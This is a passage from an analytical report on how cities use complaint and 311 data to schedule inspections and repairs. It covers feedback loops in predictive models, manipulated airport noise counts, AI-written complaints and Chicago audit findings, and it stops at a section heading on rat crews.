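A city may gain little from adding Yelp reviews to its inspection data. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) ran a pilot with Boston's inspection department that compared three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect: the inspectors' own judgment, each restaurant's average number of past violations, and a model trained on past inspections and Yelp data. Both data-based methods did far better than the inspectors' judgment, but the model did only slightly better than the simple average. The model also used a more sophisticated method, so the Yelp data may not explain even that small gain.

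Chicago took the labels for its restaurant inspection scheduling model from routine visits. According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), the health department left complaint-driven inspections out of the training and test data to avoid bias. The model changes only the order of routine visits, not how many each restaurant gets. But labels from inspectors bring their own problems. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) compared the average time to find a critical violation and found that the model still treated inspections unequally.

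### New York ranked complaints by fire risk

A city can also keep using complaints to choose which places to inspect but stop using them to decide which to inspect first. New York did this with illegal conversions, in which owners divide homes into more units than the law allows. In Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City*, Michael Flowers, who led the city's data analysis, said the city was sending inspectors "where the complaints are instead of where the conditions are". He explained that complaints were concentrated in lower Manhattan, but inspectors were far more likely to find conversions in Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx.

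After fatal fires in 2011, Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced that the city would rank these complaints by risk factors from past fires, according to CityRealty. The Habitat Group reports that the deployed system scored every complaint on four measures historically associated with dangerous fires. Joint teams from the fire and buildings departments inspected the high-risk addresses within 48 hours.

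This avoids part of the label error. Every address on the list already has a complaint, so the ranking depends on how dangerous the building is likely to be, not on how many people call. But a dangerous house that nobody complains about is still missing from the list. Residents of the outer boroughs did complain, filing 8,889 complaints about illegal conversions in Queens in 2012, according to DNAinfo's *Number of illegally converted apartments busted by city plummets since 2012* (2016).

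The figures New York City published in September 2012 do not measure the share of inspections that ended in an order to vacate the building, although popular accounts credit the ranking with a steep rise in that share.

| Fiscal year | Complaints where inspectors got in | Of those, violations written | Complaints that led to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 24.5% |
| 2011 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
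| 2012 | 46.4% | 53.5% | 24.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. About a quarter of complaints led to a violation in each year, including the first full year of the new system. The claim about vacate orders could still be true, because a new ranking changes which complaints inspectors reach first. They could find more danger among the top-ranked addresses while the overall share stayed the same. The joint teams were also supposed to get into more buildings, but the figures cover all complaints, so they don't show whether the teams did so at the high-risk addresses.

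Vacate orders are a doubtful measure of success. They fell by more than half after 2012, according to DNAinfo, although the number of inspectors rose from 364 to 412. The buildings department explained that, where possible, it was encouraging owners to correct conversions without evicting anyone. A model trained to predict vacate orders would have learned the department's eviction policy as well as how dangerous the buildings were.

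The re-ranking did not end the department's dependence on complaints. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement*, published in April 2025, found that the department still relies almost exclusively on 311 complaints for enforcement.

### Do repairs lead to more reports?

The analysis so far assumes that people's propensity to report is fixed, but a city can change it by responding to reports. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, by Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, uses 399,364 reports that 154,957 people made through Britain's FixMyStreet between 2007 and 2013 to examine whether people whose first problem was fixed reported again.

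In the raw data, 24.1 percent of people whose problem was marked as fixed made another report, compared with 13.6 percent of the others. But most of the information about repairs came from the reporters themselves, and someone who returns to the website to mark a pothole as fixed is probably already an active user. The researchers therefore excluded those cases and counted a problem as fixed only if the council or another user marked it within 35 days. They then looked for further reports between day 35 and the end of the year.

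After adjusting for the date, the council and whether the first report included a photo, the researchers estimated that 18.2 percent of people whose problem was fixed reported again, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest, a relative difference of 57 percent. The effect on the total number of reports was small, and they do not claim to have shown causation. People who write clearer reports, for instance, may get faster repairs and also be more likely to report again.

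Even if the whole difference is causal, this loop would widen the gap between districts at first and then level off. Suppose a council quickly fixes 80 percent of first reports in one district and 20 percent in another. About 16.9 percent of first-time users in the first district would report again, compared with 12.9 percent in the second. The rate of quick fixes would be four times as high in the first district, but the rate of repeat reporting would be only about 30 percent higher, and it could never be more than 57 percent higher.

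Fast repairs also have the opposite effect, because they leave less time for duplicate reports. A pothole that attracts 0.1 further reports a day will get two on average if it stays open for 20 days, but only one if a crew fills it after 10. A model trained on the total number of reports would predict less need where crews work quickly. Akpinar and colleagues raise a similar concern in their Bogotá study: if patrols deter crime, reports fall, and the model moves the patrols elsewhere.

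Trust can change faster than service. The Bogotá study cites Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), who found that residents of Milwaukee were far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man, particularly in Black neighborhoods. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policy in Bolivia, allows for such changes by tracking crimes and reports separately. In that model, a reform that increases trust can raise the number of police records without any increase in crime. A city that watched only the records could mistake its success for a crime wave. (Residents may also send extra reports on purpose once they learn that numbers bring crews, which is a separate problem.)

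### When inspections create the next round of labels

A stronger loop can develop when the city's own visits produce the data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn that contains balls of two colors, one for each area of a precinct. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that color to the urn. The balls represent the police record, which sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

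If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer's visits settle at a share that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each color at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, including 90 to 10, so the mix of balls in the urn does not reliably show that the areas have the same crime rate, even after many visits.

If a visit finds crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the urn runs away. Let x be the share of balls that belong to the second area. The chance that the next added ball has its color is

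0.11x / [0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)]

This is greater than x for every mix of colors, so the second area's share tends to grow. In the limit, the officer visits only that area, although dividing visits in proportion to crime would give it 52 percent of them.

However, the share can take a very long time to approach the limit. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color and grows at its average pace, the second area reaches a 60 percent share only after about 7,100 discovered crimes, which would take more than 180 years at one visit a day. A larger difference in crime makes the share change faster. So does a short memory, because old records no longer slow the change.

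Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They removed each ball from the urn with a probability of 1 percent per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved toward sending every patrol to the first area instead of the correct 57 percent. They also ran an implementation of PredPol's model on Oakland data, and its allocations varied widely from one simulation to the next.

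Resident reports weaken the feedback, because they also come from areas the officer did not visit, but they do not remove it. When reports and discoveries are weighted equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60 percent of patrols instead of the correct 57. In simulations of PredPol's model, runaway feedback remained a risk even with many resident reports. Both results are based on the assumption that residents report in proportion to crime.

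Suppose an inspector who visits block A has a 0.30 probability of finding a problem, while the probability that a resident files a report is 0.09. For block B, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.12.

| Records that determine visits | Eventual share of visits to A |
|---|---|
| Reports only | 43% |
| Reports and inspectors' discoveries, equally weighted | 60% |
| Inspectors' discoveries only | 100% |
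| Share in proportion to risk | 67% |

Here the feedback helps, because it pushes visits toward the riskier block and so partly offsets the under-reporting. If the block that under-reports had the lower risk, both errors would reduce its visits, leaving it with fewer than reports alone would give it.

Ensign and colleagues propose removing the loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If the officer spends 90 percent of visits in one area, the system discards 90 percent of the crimes discovered there and 10 percent of those discovered in the other. Each area then adds records in proportion to its crime rather than its visits. The correction worked in their simulations, with and without resident reports, but they warn that it may fail when reports do not track crime. It also requires some visits to every area, because weighting cannot replace data that was never collected.

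How much this matters depends on the type of record. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field trial in Pittsburgh, argues that feedback is more likely with drug arrests than with violent crimes, whose reporting depends less on police presence. According to Akpinar and colleagues, officers made only four arrests during the trial's 20,000 patrols, so the patrols would have added very few arrests to the data.

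A 311 queue is closer to the Pittsburgh case because most of its records come from residents. The feedback loop could still arise from records that employees create, such as the nearby sidewalk repairs that Boston's crews log themselves. A model trained on those records would partly learn where the crews had already been.

The direction of the error also depends on how the city records complaints that were never inspected. Suppose two neighborhoods each send 100 complaints, of which 20 are serious. Inspectors check all 100 in the first but only the 25 worst-looking ones in the second, where they find 15 serious problems. If the city records unchecked complaints as harmless, the second neighborhood has a rate of 15 percent and looks safer than the first, which has a rate of 20 percent. If the city leaves unchecked complaints out, the second neighborhood's rate is 15/25, or 60 percent, and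 a model would send more inspectors there.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the latter effect bias reversal. In their basic model, the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the resulting labels favors that group. A model may therefore repeat past neglect or reverse it, and a city can't predict which without knowing how its database codes a missing inspection.

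### What a learned dispatcher is rewarded for

*Scaling the Queue* applies reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest score, to complaints at New York's Department of Buildings. The systems are offline prototypes that the researchers tested on past records and in simulations, and the department has not deployed them. The score, or reward, has four parts with adjustable weights:

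reward = α₁ × speed − α₂ × cost + α₃ × equity + α₄ × housing retention

Housing retention stands for keeping homes available to live in. The equity part compares richer and poorer neighborhoods:

equity = −| E_rich / N_rich − E_poor / N_poor |

E is the number of complaints the software correctly escalates, and N is the number of complaints from that group of neighborhoods. The equity score is highest, at zero, when the two shares are equal. If N counts only complaints, a neighborhood that reports half of its problems can get half as much help per problem even when the equity score is perfect.

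The researchers recognize this and propose replacing N with an estimate of the actual number of incidents. They divide the number of complaints, C, by an estimated reporting propensity of 1 − D/C, where D is the number of duplicates. This formula appears to be backwards. If residents of one area send 40 complaints about 10 problems, 30 are duplicates, so the estimated propensity is 0.25 and the estimated number of incidents is 160. If another area sends 10 complaints about 8 problems, the estimated propensity is 0.8 and the estimated number of incidents is 12.5.

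Liu and colleagues, whom the paper cites for the method, treat frequent duplicates as a sign that people report readily, but the formula treats them as a sign of the opposite. The correction would therefore make the areas with the most persistent callers appear to have the most hidden problems. The paper describes the correction as a step before each round of training but elsewhere lists it as the top priority for future work, so it is unclear whether the results include it.

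For heating complaints, the best learned policy closed about 101 violations in a simulated year, compared with 80 for random choices. The paper gives no count for the department's current rule. For elevators, the current rule beat every learned policy.

In a test, one system flagged 98.7 percent of boiler defects. It would have sent inspectors to 36 percent of the cases, and about four in five of those inspections would have found nothing. That could be a sensible trade, since the researchers give a missed defect 26 times the weight of a wasted visit. But they split the records at random rather than by date, so the same boiler may have appeared in both training and testing. This could make the system look better than it would be on new cases.

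Adding the equity part brought richer and poorer neighborhoods close to parity and reduced the number of processed complaints by about 4 to 7 percent. This is evidence that the objective matters, because the same kind of software without the equity part narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, the parity is measured among complaints, and which escalations count as "correct" depends on the recorded outcomes of past inspections. The researchers warn that areas with few escalations have few recorded defects, and that retraining on the system's own decisions could make this worse.

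They suggest escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints to find out what the system misses. That would work against the loop in the urn model, since it produces labels for complaints that the system did not select. But the system can act only on records in the department's files. If a tenant without heat never calls, the software has no complaint to escalate and loses no reward, whatever weight the city puts on equity.

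## Can complaint counts be manipulated?

People manipulate complaint counts when they send reports to change the count or to make trouble for someone, rather than to tell the city about a problem. Neighbors in Portland, for instance, have used code complaints against each other. The errors described so far don't require bad intent. Residents of East can report three times as many potholes as residents of West without trying to influence the count.

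A complaint database does not record motives, however. Someone who complains about every plane over her house may be describing her day accurately, or she may hope that a high count will embarrass the airport. The count rises by the same amount either way, so officials have to decide how much weight to give one person without knowing why she complains.

### One household and 6,852 complaints

Airport noise is a good test because most of the largest US airports publish complaint figures. Dourado and Russell (2016) collected these figures for nine airports in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*. The table shows six of the nine airports, with figures for 2015 except where noted.

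| Airport | Complaints in the year | From a few complainers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Dulles | 1,223 | 1,024 from one person | 84% |
| Reagan National | 8,760 | 6,852 from one household | 78% |
| Denver | 4,870 | 3,555 from one person | 73% |
| Seattle-Tacoma (2014) | 1,006 | 648 from three people | 64% |
| Portland | 688 | 420 from five people | 61% |
| Phoenix | 24,247 | 3,814 from 13 households | 16% |

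One household near Reagan National complained almost 19 times a day, making the airport's complaint total 4.6 times as large as the 1,908 it would otherwise have had. Plane & Pilot's *Astronaut Files Thousands Of Airport Noise Complaints* identifies the complainant as an Italian astronaut, whose own account of the number does not match the airport's data.

The study comes from the Mercatus Center, which MPR News' *Researchers* (2016) describes as generally anti-regulation. Some of its examples come from extreme months. For Las Vegas, its table gives September 2015, when one person made 98 percent of the calls, but its chart shows 56 percent for August. Even so, one person made most of the calls in every month of that year.

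Many people can be bothered even when a few make most of the complaints. San Francisco's airport received 890,376 complaints in 2015 from 9,561 callers, an average of 93 each. Denver's complaints came from 42 households. San Francisco had about 183 times as many complaints as Denver but roughly 228 times as many complainants, so counting people instead of complaints would make its lead larger.

The Washington Post's *FAA Study Finds Noise from Airplanes, Helicopters Much More Annoying* (2021) reports that a federal study found aircraft noise much more annoying than noise from other sources. The study measured annoyance rather than complaints, and most annoyed people presumably never call to complain.

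### Complaints at the press of a button

Airnoise is a service that files airplane noise complaints when users press a button. It searches public flight data for the aircraft nearest the user's home and sends the details to the airport. The button costs $24, and users can file 15 complaints a month for free or any number for $5 a month, according to HeraldNet's *With push of button, complaint on airplane noise is filed*.

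One Maryland user filed more than 3,275 complaints in 30 days (Aratani, 2018), or about 109 a day. At that pace, she would match the number of complaints Reagan National received from all callers in 2015 within 81 days. UECNA's *Complaining about aircraft noise with a button*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes 279 users flooding the airports' systems.

The button also changes what a complaint means. A user who can't identify the plane can ask Airnoise to file a complaint against the closest aircraft, which may not be the one that made the noise. A household that used to phone once a week but now presses the button 20 times a week adds 19 complaints, even if the noise stays the same.

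Airports in noisy areas reported dramatic increases in complaints after the device appeared, according to AVweb's *Small Device Drives Airport Noise Complaints*. The device may not explain all of the increase, because some homes had become noisier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air traffic, was moving flights onto denser and more direct routes in those years, and Dourado and Russell note that complaints rose significantly at airports where it did so.

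Some airports have themselves made it easier to complain. The Naples Airport Authority in Florida launched a free app for noise comments in December 2024, according to AviationPros' *Naples Airport Authority Launches New Mobile App for Submitting Noise Comments* (2024).

### Did the complaints move any aircraft?

There is little evidence that they did. Airport officials often play down complaints as coming from a few people, according to HeraldNet, and the officials have limited power over flights. At Reagan National, the FAA chooses the routes and typically sends planes over the Potomac and Anacostia rivers to avoid densely populated areas, according to the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists collecting and sharing complaint data among the FAA's steps to address helicopter noise around Washington, though this does not itself reduce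 the noise.

Dourado and Russell worry that a small group has pushed national policy too far toward quiet. Their evidence is that aircraft noise standards have only become stricter, with new requirements in 2000, 2006 and 2018. They call this evidence circumstantial, and it is weak even by that standard, because regulators might have tightened the standards after engines improved, or because many people who never complain dislike the noise. The study had no data on complaints sent to the FAA or to Congress, which would matter more for national rules. It also does not connect airports' spending on home insulation to the number of complaints.

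The airport totals were therefore easy to inflate, but nobody has shown that inflating them achieved much. One likely reason is that officials could see who was calling and discounted the totals. A queue that automatically gives priority to problems with more reports, like the one New York's parks department uses for trees, has less protection against inflated counts. But officials who are used to discounting totals may also dismiss complaints from a neighborhood where the noise has become much worse.

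### Three defenses and what they discard

A city can merge duplicate reports, limit how many reports it counts from each household, or count each household only once. The hypothetical example below applies each rule to one month of complaints.

| Complaints | Raw count | Duplicates merged | At most five per household | Distinct households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household, about 900 separate flights | 900 | 900 | 5 | 1 |
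| One household without heat, calling every day | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Twenty households, about one dim street light | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The cold apartment is probably the most urgent case, but no column ranks it first. The flights rank first in the raw and merged counts, and the street light ranks first in the other two columns.

Merging reports doesn't reduce the flight complaints, because each flight is a separate incident. It does reduce the tenant's 30 calls to one, but the later calls show that the heat is still off. A city that keeps only the first report also cannot tell a broken traffic light at a busy junction from one on an empty road. Merging can also combine reports of two nearby potholes, so a crew fills one and the city closes both. A city can avoid some of these losses by creating a single work order but keeping the number and dates of the reports. It should also treat a call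 after a repair as a new report, since the repair may have failed.

A cap on reports per household removes most of the influence of a button that files noise complaints. But a home with 40 loud flights a day then counts the same as a home with one loud flight a week, as long as both households reach the cap. Caps also discard reports that people file on behalf of their neighbors, and on FixMyStreet the most frequent reporters narrowed the gap between richer and poorer areas.

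Counting distinct households keeps some information about how many people a problem affects. If a boiler fails in a building with 40 apartments, up to 40 households can complain, compared with one for a detached house. But a road with five houses can never have more than five complaints from its residents, however dangerous the road is. The city also has to know who is reporting, which may discourage a tenant who is afraid of the landlord from complaining.

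Organized groups can get around a household count by recruiting more households. When a go-kart track was at risk of losing its lease, its operators appealed for support on social media. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* reports that people used AI to help send the council 3,682 submissions, almost all backing the track. Many of them may have sincerely wanted to keep it. The operators boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. Reading them at 200 words a minute takes about 29 hours, so the 45 days would have to include a lot of other work.

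Repeat complaints can also be useful evidence. In New York, they helped predict building violations. Deleting every repeat would remove that information along with the abuse.

Another defense is to check complaints individually. New York residents can send photos and videos of vehicles they believe are idling illegally. An AI tool recommends whether a violation occurred, and staff make the decision, according to City & State New York's *How NYC government is using AI*. The number of complaints then matters less than what each one contains. This works only for problems that residents can photograph or film, and the city was still reviewing the tool.

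### Complaints written with AI

The noise button made one narrow kind of complaint easier to file. Chatbots do the same for almost any written complaint. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) considered 2,288 public services and found 84 cases, across 11 countries, in which a surge in demand strained a service and someone attributed the surge to AI. Government officials made the attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources such as news outlets did in the other 26.

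The researchers say their method cannot show that AI caused the surges, but argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. Officials read the same news about AI and may give the same explanation because of it, which weakens this argument. The researchers also included only cases where someone had blamed AI. They had yearly volume figures for only 25 of the 84 cases, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

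Complaints to Britain's Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold over the same period, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. Neither figure includes a count of complaints written with AI.

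The American figures suggest that motive matters as well as the effort of filing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and 88 percent concerned credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). People have a motive to file these complaints because a better credit record is worth money. Schmitz and colleagues expect the highest risk where a successful request is valuable but used to be difficult to write. A pothole report is easy to file and earns the reporter nothing, so 311 may have less of this problem than courts or financial regulators do.

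In Britain, longer complaints may be a bigger problem than more complaints. An organization of local government lawyers reported that most complaints had become ten times as long, with one reaching about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article. The complaints concern matters such as social care, trash collection, parking fines and planning applications. A caseworker for one member of Parliament estimated that half of the office's emails involved AI. Yet London's transport authority received only 5 percent more freedom of information requests in 2025–26 than in its previous record year.

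Schmitz and colleagues found a similar pattern, with greater complexity in 90 percent of their cases and greater numbers in 60 percent. A longer complaint does not move a problem up a queue sorted by number of reports, but it takes more staff time, so everyone in the queue waits longer.

Welsh councils describe the same trend. Newport has had a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Rhondda Cynon Taf noted an increase in social services complaints that residents had probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Ceredigion changed its complaints policy in response (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*).

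Staff can often recognize AI in a long letter, but a report filed by software through a 311 form that asks for a category, an address and a photo would look like any other. The lack of documented AI surges in pothole reports is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

Deliberate abuse seems uncommon so far. Most of the 84 cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. A few involved organized campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations, and some involved fraud, such as fake medical certificates submitted for disability benefits in Brazil.

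### AI in New York's 311 app

Cities are also adding AI to their own reporting systems. New York introduced a photo-matching tool in December 2025 to help people who don't know what the city calls a problem. A resident uploads a photo, chooses from the suggested request types and gets a partly completed form, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation.

The app also has an AI text search, which can fail on simple requests. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes typing "sewer backup" after a foul smell woke residents of his building at midnight. The search did not find the right category. One failed search does not establish an error rate, but a resident who gives up at that point leaves no report for the city to count.

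Better matching cannot help when no category exists for a request. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026) describes calling 311 with a question about a city identity card. The operator brought in a Mandarin interpreter but could not open a case because 311 had no category for the card.

It will be hard to tell whether the AI tools increase reporting. App contacts rose by 12 percent, from 740,000 to 832,000, between July–October 2024 and the same months of 2025, according to the City of New York's *Preliminary Mayor’s Management Report*. The photo tool did not exist yet, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute growth that had already begun to the tool. Over the same period, completed service requests fell by 2 percent and phone calls by almost 6 percent, so some of the extra app users may have switched from calling.

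The app accounted for only 2.6 million of 311's 36.5 million contacts in 2025, compared with 17 million phone calls, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Visits NYC311 Call Center to Thank Staff* (2026).

Other cities could provide a better test. SeeClickFix, a 311 system sold to local governments, added AI category search and photo analysis in February 2026, and each customer can turn them on or off (CivicPlus, *February 13, 2026 SeeClickFix 311 CRM Release Notes*, 2026). Researchers could compare reports from cities that did and did not turn the tools on, ideally by neighborhood.

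### Does cheaper reporting narrow the gap?

The effect of AI reporting tools depends on who uses them and what was stopping the others from reporting. The table shows what might happen in East and West if AI made reporting easier. As before, each has 100 potholes, and repairs are divided in proportion to reports.

| | Reports in East | Reports in West | Repairs in East, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
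| Before AI | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Residents report a quarter of the previously unreported potholes in both districts | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Only East's residents do so | 70 | 20 | 31 |
| East's residents report the same potholes twice, and the city fails to merge duplicates | 120 | 20 | 34 |

In the second row, the hopeful case, the same improvement adds more reports in West because West has more unreported potholes. AI can explain procedures, translate and write formal text, which should help most where language or paperwork was the obstacle. New York already translates text messages to and from 311 in ten languages. A pending New York City Council bill, *NYC Council Introduction 487* (2026), would require human translators for the app.

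The other rows are also plausible. The most capable AI tools cost money, and people who already complain may complain more. Making complaints easier to write also does little for a resident who stopped reporting problems because nobody fixed the last three streetlights they reported.

Governments' reactions to AI tools could matter as much as the tools. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that states have long used difficult procedures to limit demand, and that AI removes this limit. Officials can restore it quickly with fees, caps or in-person appointments, and they had added an obstacle of this kind in 14 of the 84 cases. These obstacles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people the most. AI could therefore bring new people into the system, and the obstacles added in response could then exclude them while experienced complainers still get through. Verifying identities would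 let a city enforce caps without charging fees, but it would exclude some of the people who now report anonymously.

Nobody appears to have measured which of these effects is larger. Schmitz and colleagues did not record the income, language or neighborhood of the people filing, and rising totals don't show who filed. A test would need to compare reporting of the same kinds of problem in richer and poorer areas before and after the tools became available, and use inspections to check whether the problems themselves had changed.

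## What have city auditors found about complaint-based service?

Complaint records alone rarely show how much work a city left undone. Laws and departmental rules sometimes require a certain number of inspections whether or not anyone complains, so city auditors can compare how promptly a department answers complaints with how many of the required inspections it completes.

### Chicago kept up with complaints but skipped routine inspections

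In December 2023, Chicago's inspector general wrote to Mayor Brandon Johnson that by relying mainly on complaints, the city had raised its long-term costs and missed hazards, and that it risked neglecting people who rarely complain. The inspector general's office, which audits the city's departments, published the letter the following March (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2024). The problem had come up repeatedly over the previous decade, and the table shows four of the audits behind the inspector general's argument.

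| Audit | Response to complaints | Routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Food safety (2016) | 97.8% of inspections done within 21 days | 43.9% of high-risk establishments inspected as often as required |
| Street repairs after utility work (2018) | Almost all assigned inspections | 5% of required inspections done |
| Air pollution (2019) | 84.2% investigated within 24 hours | 16.5% of facilities inspected annually |
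| Recycling rules (2020) | 97 inspections in 2017–2019 | None |

The recycling rules covered about 60,000 businesses and 500,000 households, and the 97 inspections led to three citations. Nearly a fifth of the facilities that pollute the air had no inspection between 2015 and 2017.

The food safety figure counts a high-risk establishment, such as a restaurant, as a failure even if it got one of the two routine inspections it was supposed to get that year. Measured by visits, the shortfall was smaller. The city completed 20,900 of the 30,026 food inspections it should have done in 2015, or about 70 percent, according to DNAinfo's *Chicago Restaurants Are Not Being Inspected Often Enough Watchdog Says* (2016).

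These percentages also don't prove that complaints drew inspectors away from routine visits. If few people complain about restaurants, a health department can answer nearly every complaint with a small part of its staff.

According to Borderless Magazine's *Chicago Department of Public Health Faces Capacity Hurdles With Environmental Inspections* (2025), health officials told a city council committee that the department had done 393 routine air pollution inspections and more than 4,500 in response to complaints, which it must inspect within a day. Complaints therefore accounted for about 92 percent of the inspections. If both kinds take equally long, replacing one in ten complaint inspections with a routine one would more than double the number of routine inspections.

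The officials added that most inspections took place in high-income areas because most complaints came from there. By then the department had had years to respond to the 2019 audit. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG CDPH Air Pollution Enforcement Follow Up Report* (2021) found that the department had fully carried out 10 of 14 corrective actions, but these evidently did not end the imbalance.

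The 2024 letter has more evidence about missed work than about fairness. It describes unequal use of 311 as a risk, citing the city's own finding that majority-white neighborhoods on the North Side were more likely to file complaints. Most of the audits it summarizes measured whether the city did the required work, not which neighborhoods missed out on it. The letter collects audits that found a problem, so it can't show how often complaint-based service works well.

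One of those audits involved requests rather than complaints. Chicago's building inspectors checked new construction only when the permit holder asked them to. Of the 80 permits the auditors examined, 42 were for buildings finished without all the required inspections. Unlike a resident who is too busy to report a pothole, a builder who has cut corners has a reason not to request an inspection.

### Was the real problem a shortage of inspectors?

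Departments usually said they did not have enough staff, and the numbers partly support them. According to CBS News, Chicago had 38 food inspectors at the time of a follow-up audit and needed at least 56 more to meet the legal requirements. The city expected to hire 20. For traffic signals, the auditors calculated that the transportation department would need more than 2.5 times as many technicians and seven times as many engineers to follow best practice. With gaps that large, the departments could not have met every requirement, however they set priorities.

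The mayor's spokeswoman said the state gave the city too little money for food inspections. In *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required*, the Chicago Office of Inspector General blamed the city for failing to fund standards it had adopted. A repeat inspection cost the city about $104, but the fee was $50.

Chicago's buildings department also fell behind on complaints. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Department of Buildings Complaint-Based Inspections Audit* (2018) found that the department met its deadline for only 36.5 percent of the complaints it completed in the first five months of 2017. In June of that year, 5,473 of its 9,419 open complaints were overdue. One of these complaints described water leaking down an elevator shaft onto electrical wires. The department had 199 inspector positions, down from 249 in 2008.

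This department was behind on its complaint work, which would not be expected if Chicago's only problem were that complaints crowd out everything else. A general staff shortage fits better, but it does not explain why some types of complaint did so much worse than others.

| Type of complaint | Completed, January–May 2017 | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 802 | 99.8% |
| Electrical | 779 | 97.6% |
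| No heat | 1,239 | 81.0% |
| General building violation | 8,624 | 16.0% |
| Plumbing | 566 | 2.3% |
| Structural | 150 | 0% |

A change in state law had made it hard to hire plumbing inspectors. The auditors could not compare staffing with workload for the other bureaus because the department did not track how many inspectors each bureau had.

The auditors found that managers had told most bureaus to put permit inspections first, partly because permits bring in revenue, whereas complaint inspections carry no fee. Most supervisors had no guidance on which complaints were most serious. One supervisor printed out the complaints and left them in a stack for inspectors to pick up when they had time.

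A staff shortage can explain how much work a department leaves undone, but priorities determine which work it leaves undone. The health department had a short deadline for complaints and missed routine visits, while the buildings department favored permits and missed complaints. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Audit Finds Gaps in City’s Air Pollution Permit and Inspections Program* attributes the air pollution program's problems to both insufficient staff and the lack of written guidance on which facilities to inspect first. More inspectors would have reduced all of these backlogs, but the work managers ranked last would still have waited longest.

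The buildings department's managers also could not see their backlog clearly. Their main performance report covered only completed complaints, so unaddressed complaints did not lower the on-time rate. Like unreported potholes, these hazards were missing from the statistics, even though someone had reported them to the city.

In April 2017 the department closed 2,075 overdue construction complaints, some of them seven years old, without acting on them. The 311 system had labeled 63 of them emergencies. According to the audit, the department closed the complaints because 311 staff had asked departments to clear old records before a software upgrade. Managers said they had reviewed some of the complaints before closing them.

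The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Department of Buildings Complaint-Based Inspections Follow-Up Inquiry* (2019) reports that the backlog had fallen to 1,855 by October 2019. City law had required the department to investigate every complaint within 21 days, but a third of the department's own deadlines were longer than that. The auditors had recommended either meeting the limit or changing the law, and the city removed the limit. The law now directs the department to set priorities by public health and safety. The department had not written down how it would do so and relied on supervisors with an average of 35 years' experience in their trades.

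### The pavement estimate rests on one extra year

Complaint-based service can also waste money, even if everyone complains equally. In 2015 Chicago's auditors found that the transportation department spent almost all of its pavement budget on corrective work, such as filling potholes, mainly in response to 311 complaints. Sealing cracks earlier can keep potholes from forming.

The auditors estimated that moving $2.9 million a year from corrective to preventive work could have saved $69.5 million over 15 years, or about $4.6 million a year. They assumed that the city would resurface each street every 15 years without preventive work, and that sealing cracks would extend that interval to 16 years. The city would then do about 6 percent less resurfacing each year.

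Some of the auditors' assumptions were cautious. They assumed that a seal lasts five years, the low end of an expected range of five to eight, and that it adds one year to a street's life, the low end of a range of one to three. The reduction in resurfacing would nearly double if sealing added two years, but the city would get no benefit from the spending if sealing added none.

The estimate ignores interest, however, which overstates the benefit of prevention because the city pays for sealing years before it saves on resurfacing. The saving is about $1.60 for each dollar moved, well below the $6 to $10 in costs that a dollar of early maintenance can avoid or postpone in a federal illustration the inspector general also used. The auditors did not test their estimate on Chicago streets or recommend crack sealing for the whole network. The estimate is a reasonable argument for a trial of preventive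 work, but it is weak evidence for any exact figure.

The mayor's office replied that the city did need a "proper balance" between complaint-based and routine service. It gave examples of progress and promised to keep working with the budget office and the departments. Tree crews had already begun trimming whole areas at a time. The Chicago Office of Inspector General welcomed the reply but repeated its suggestion that the city document how it makes these choices.

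### Rat crews could be on time without reducing the number of rats

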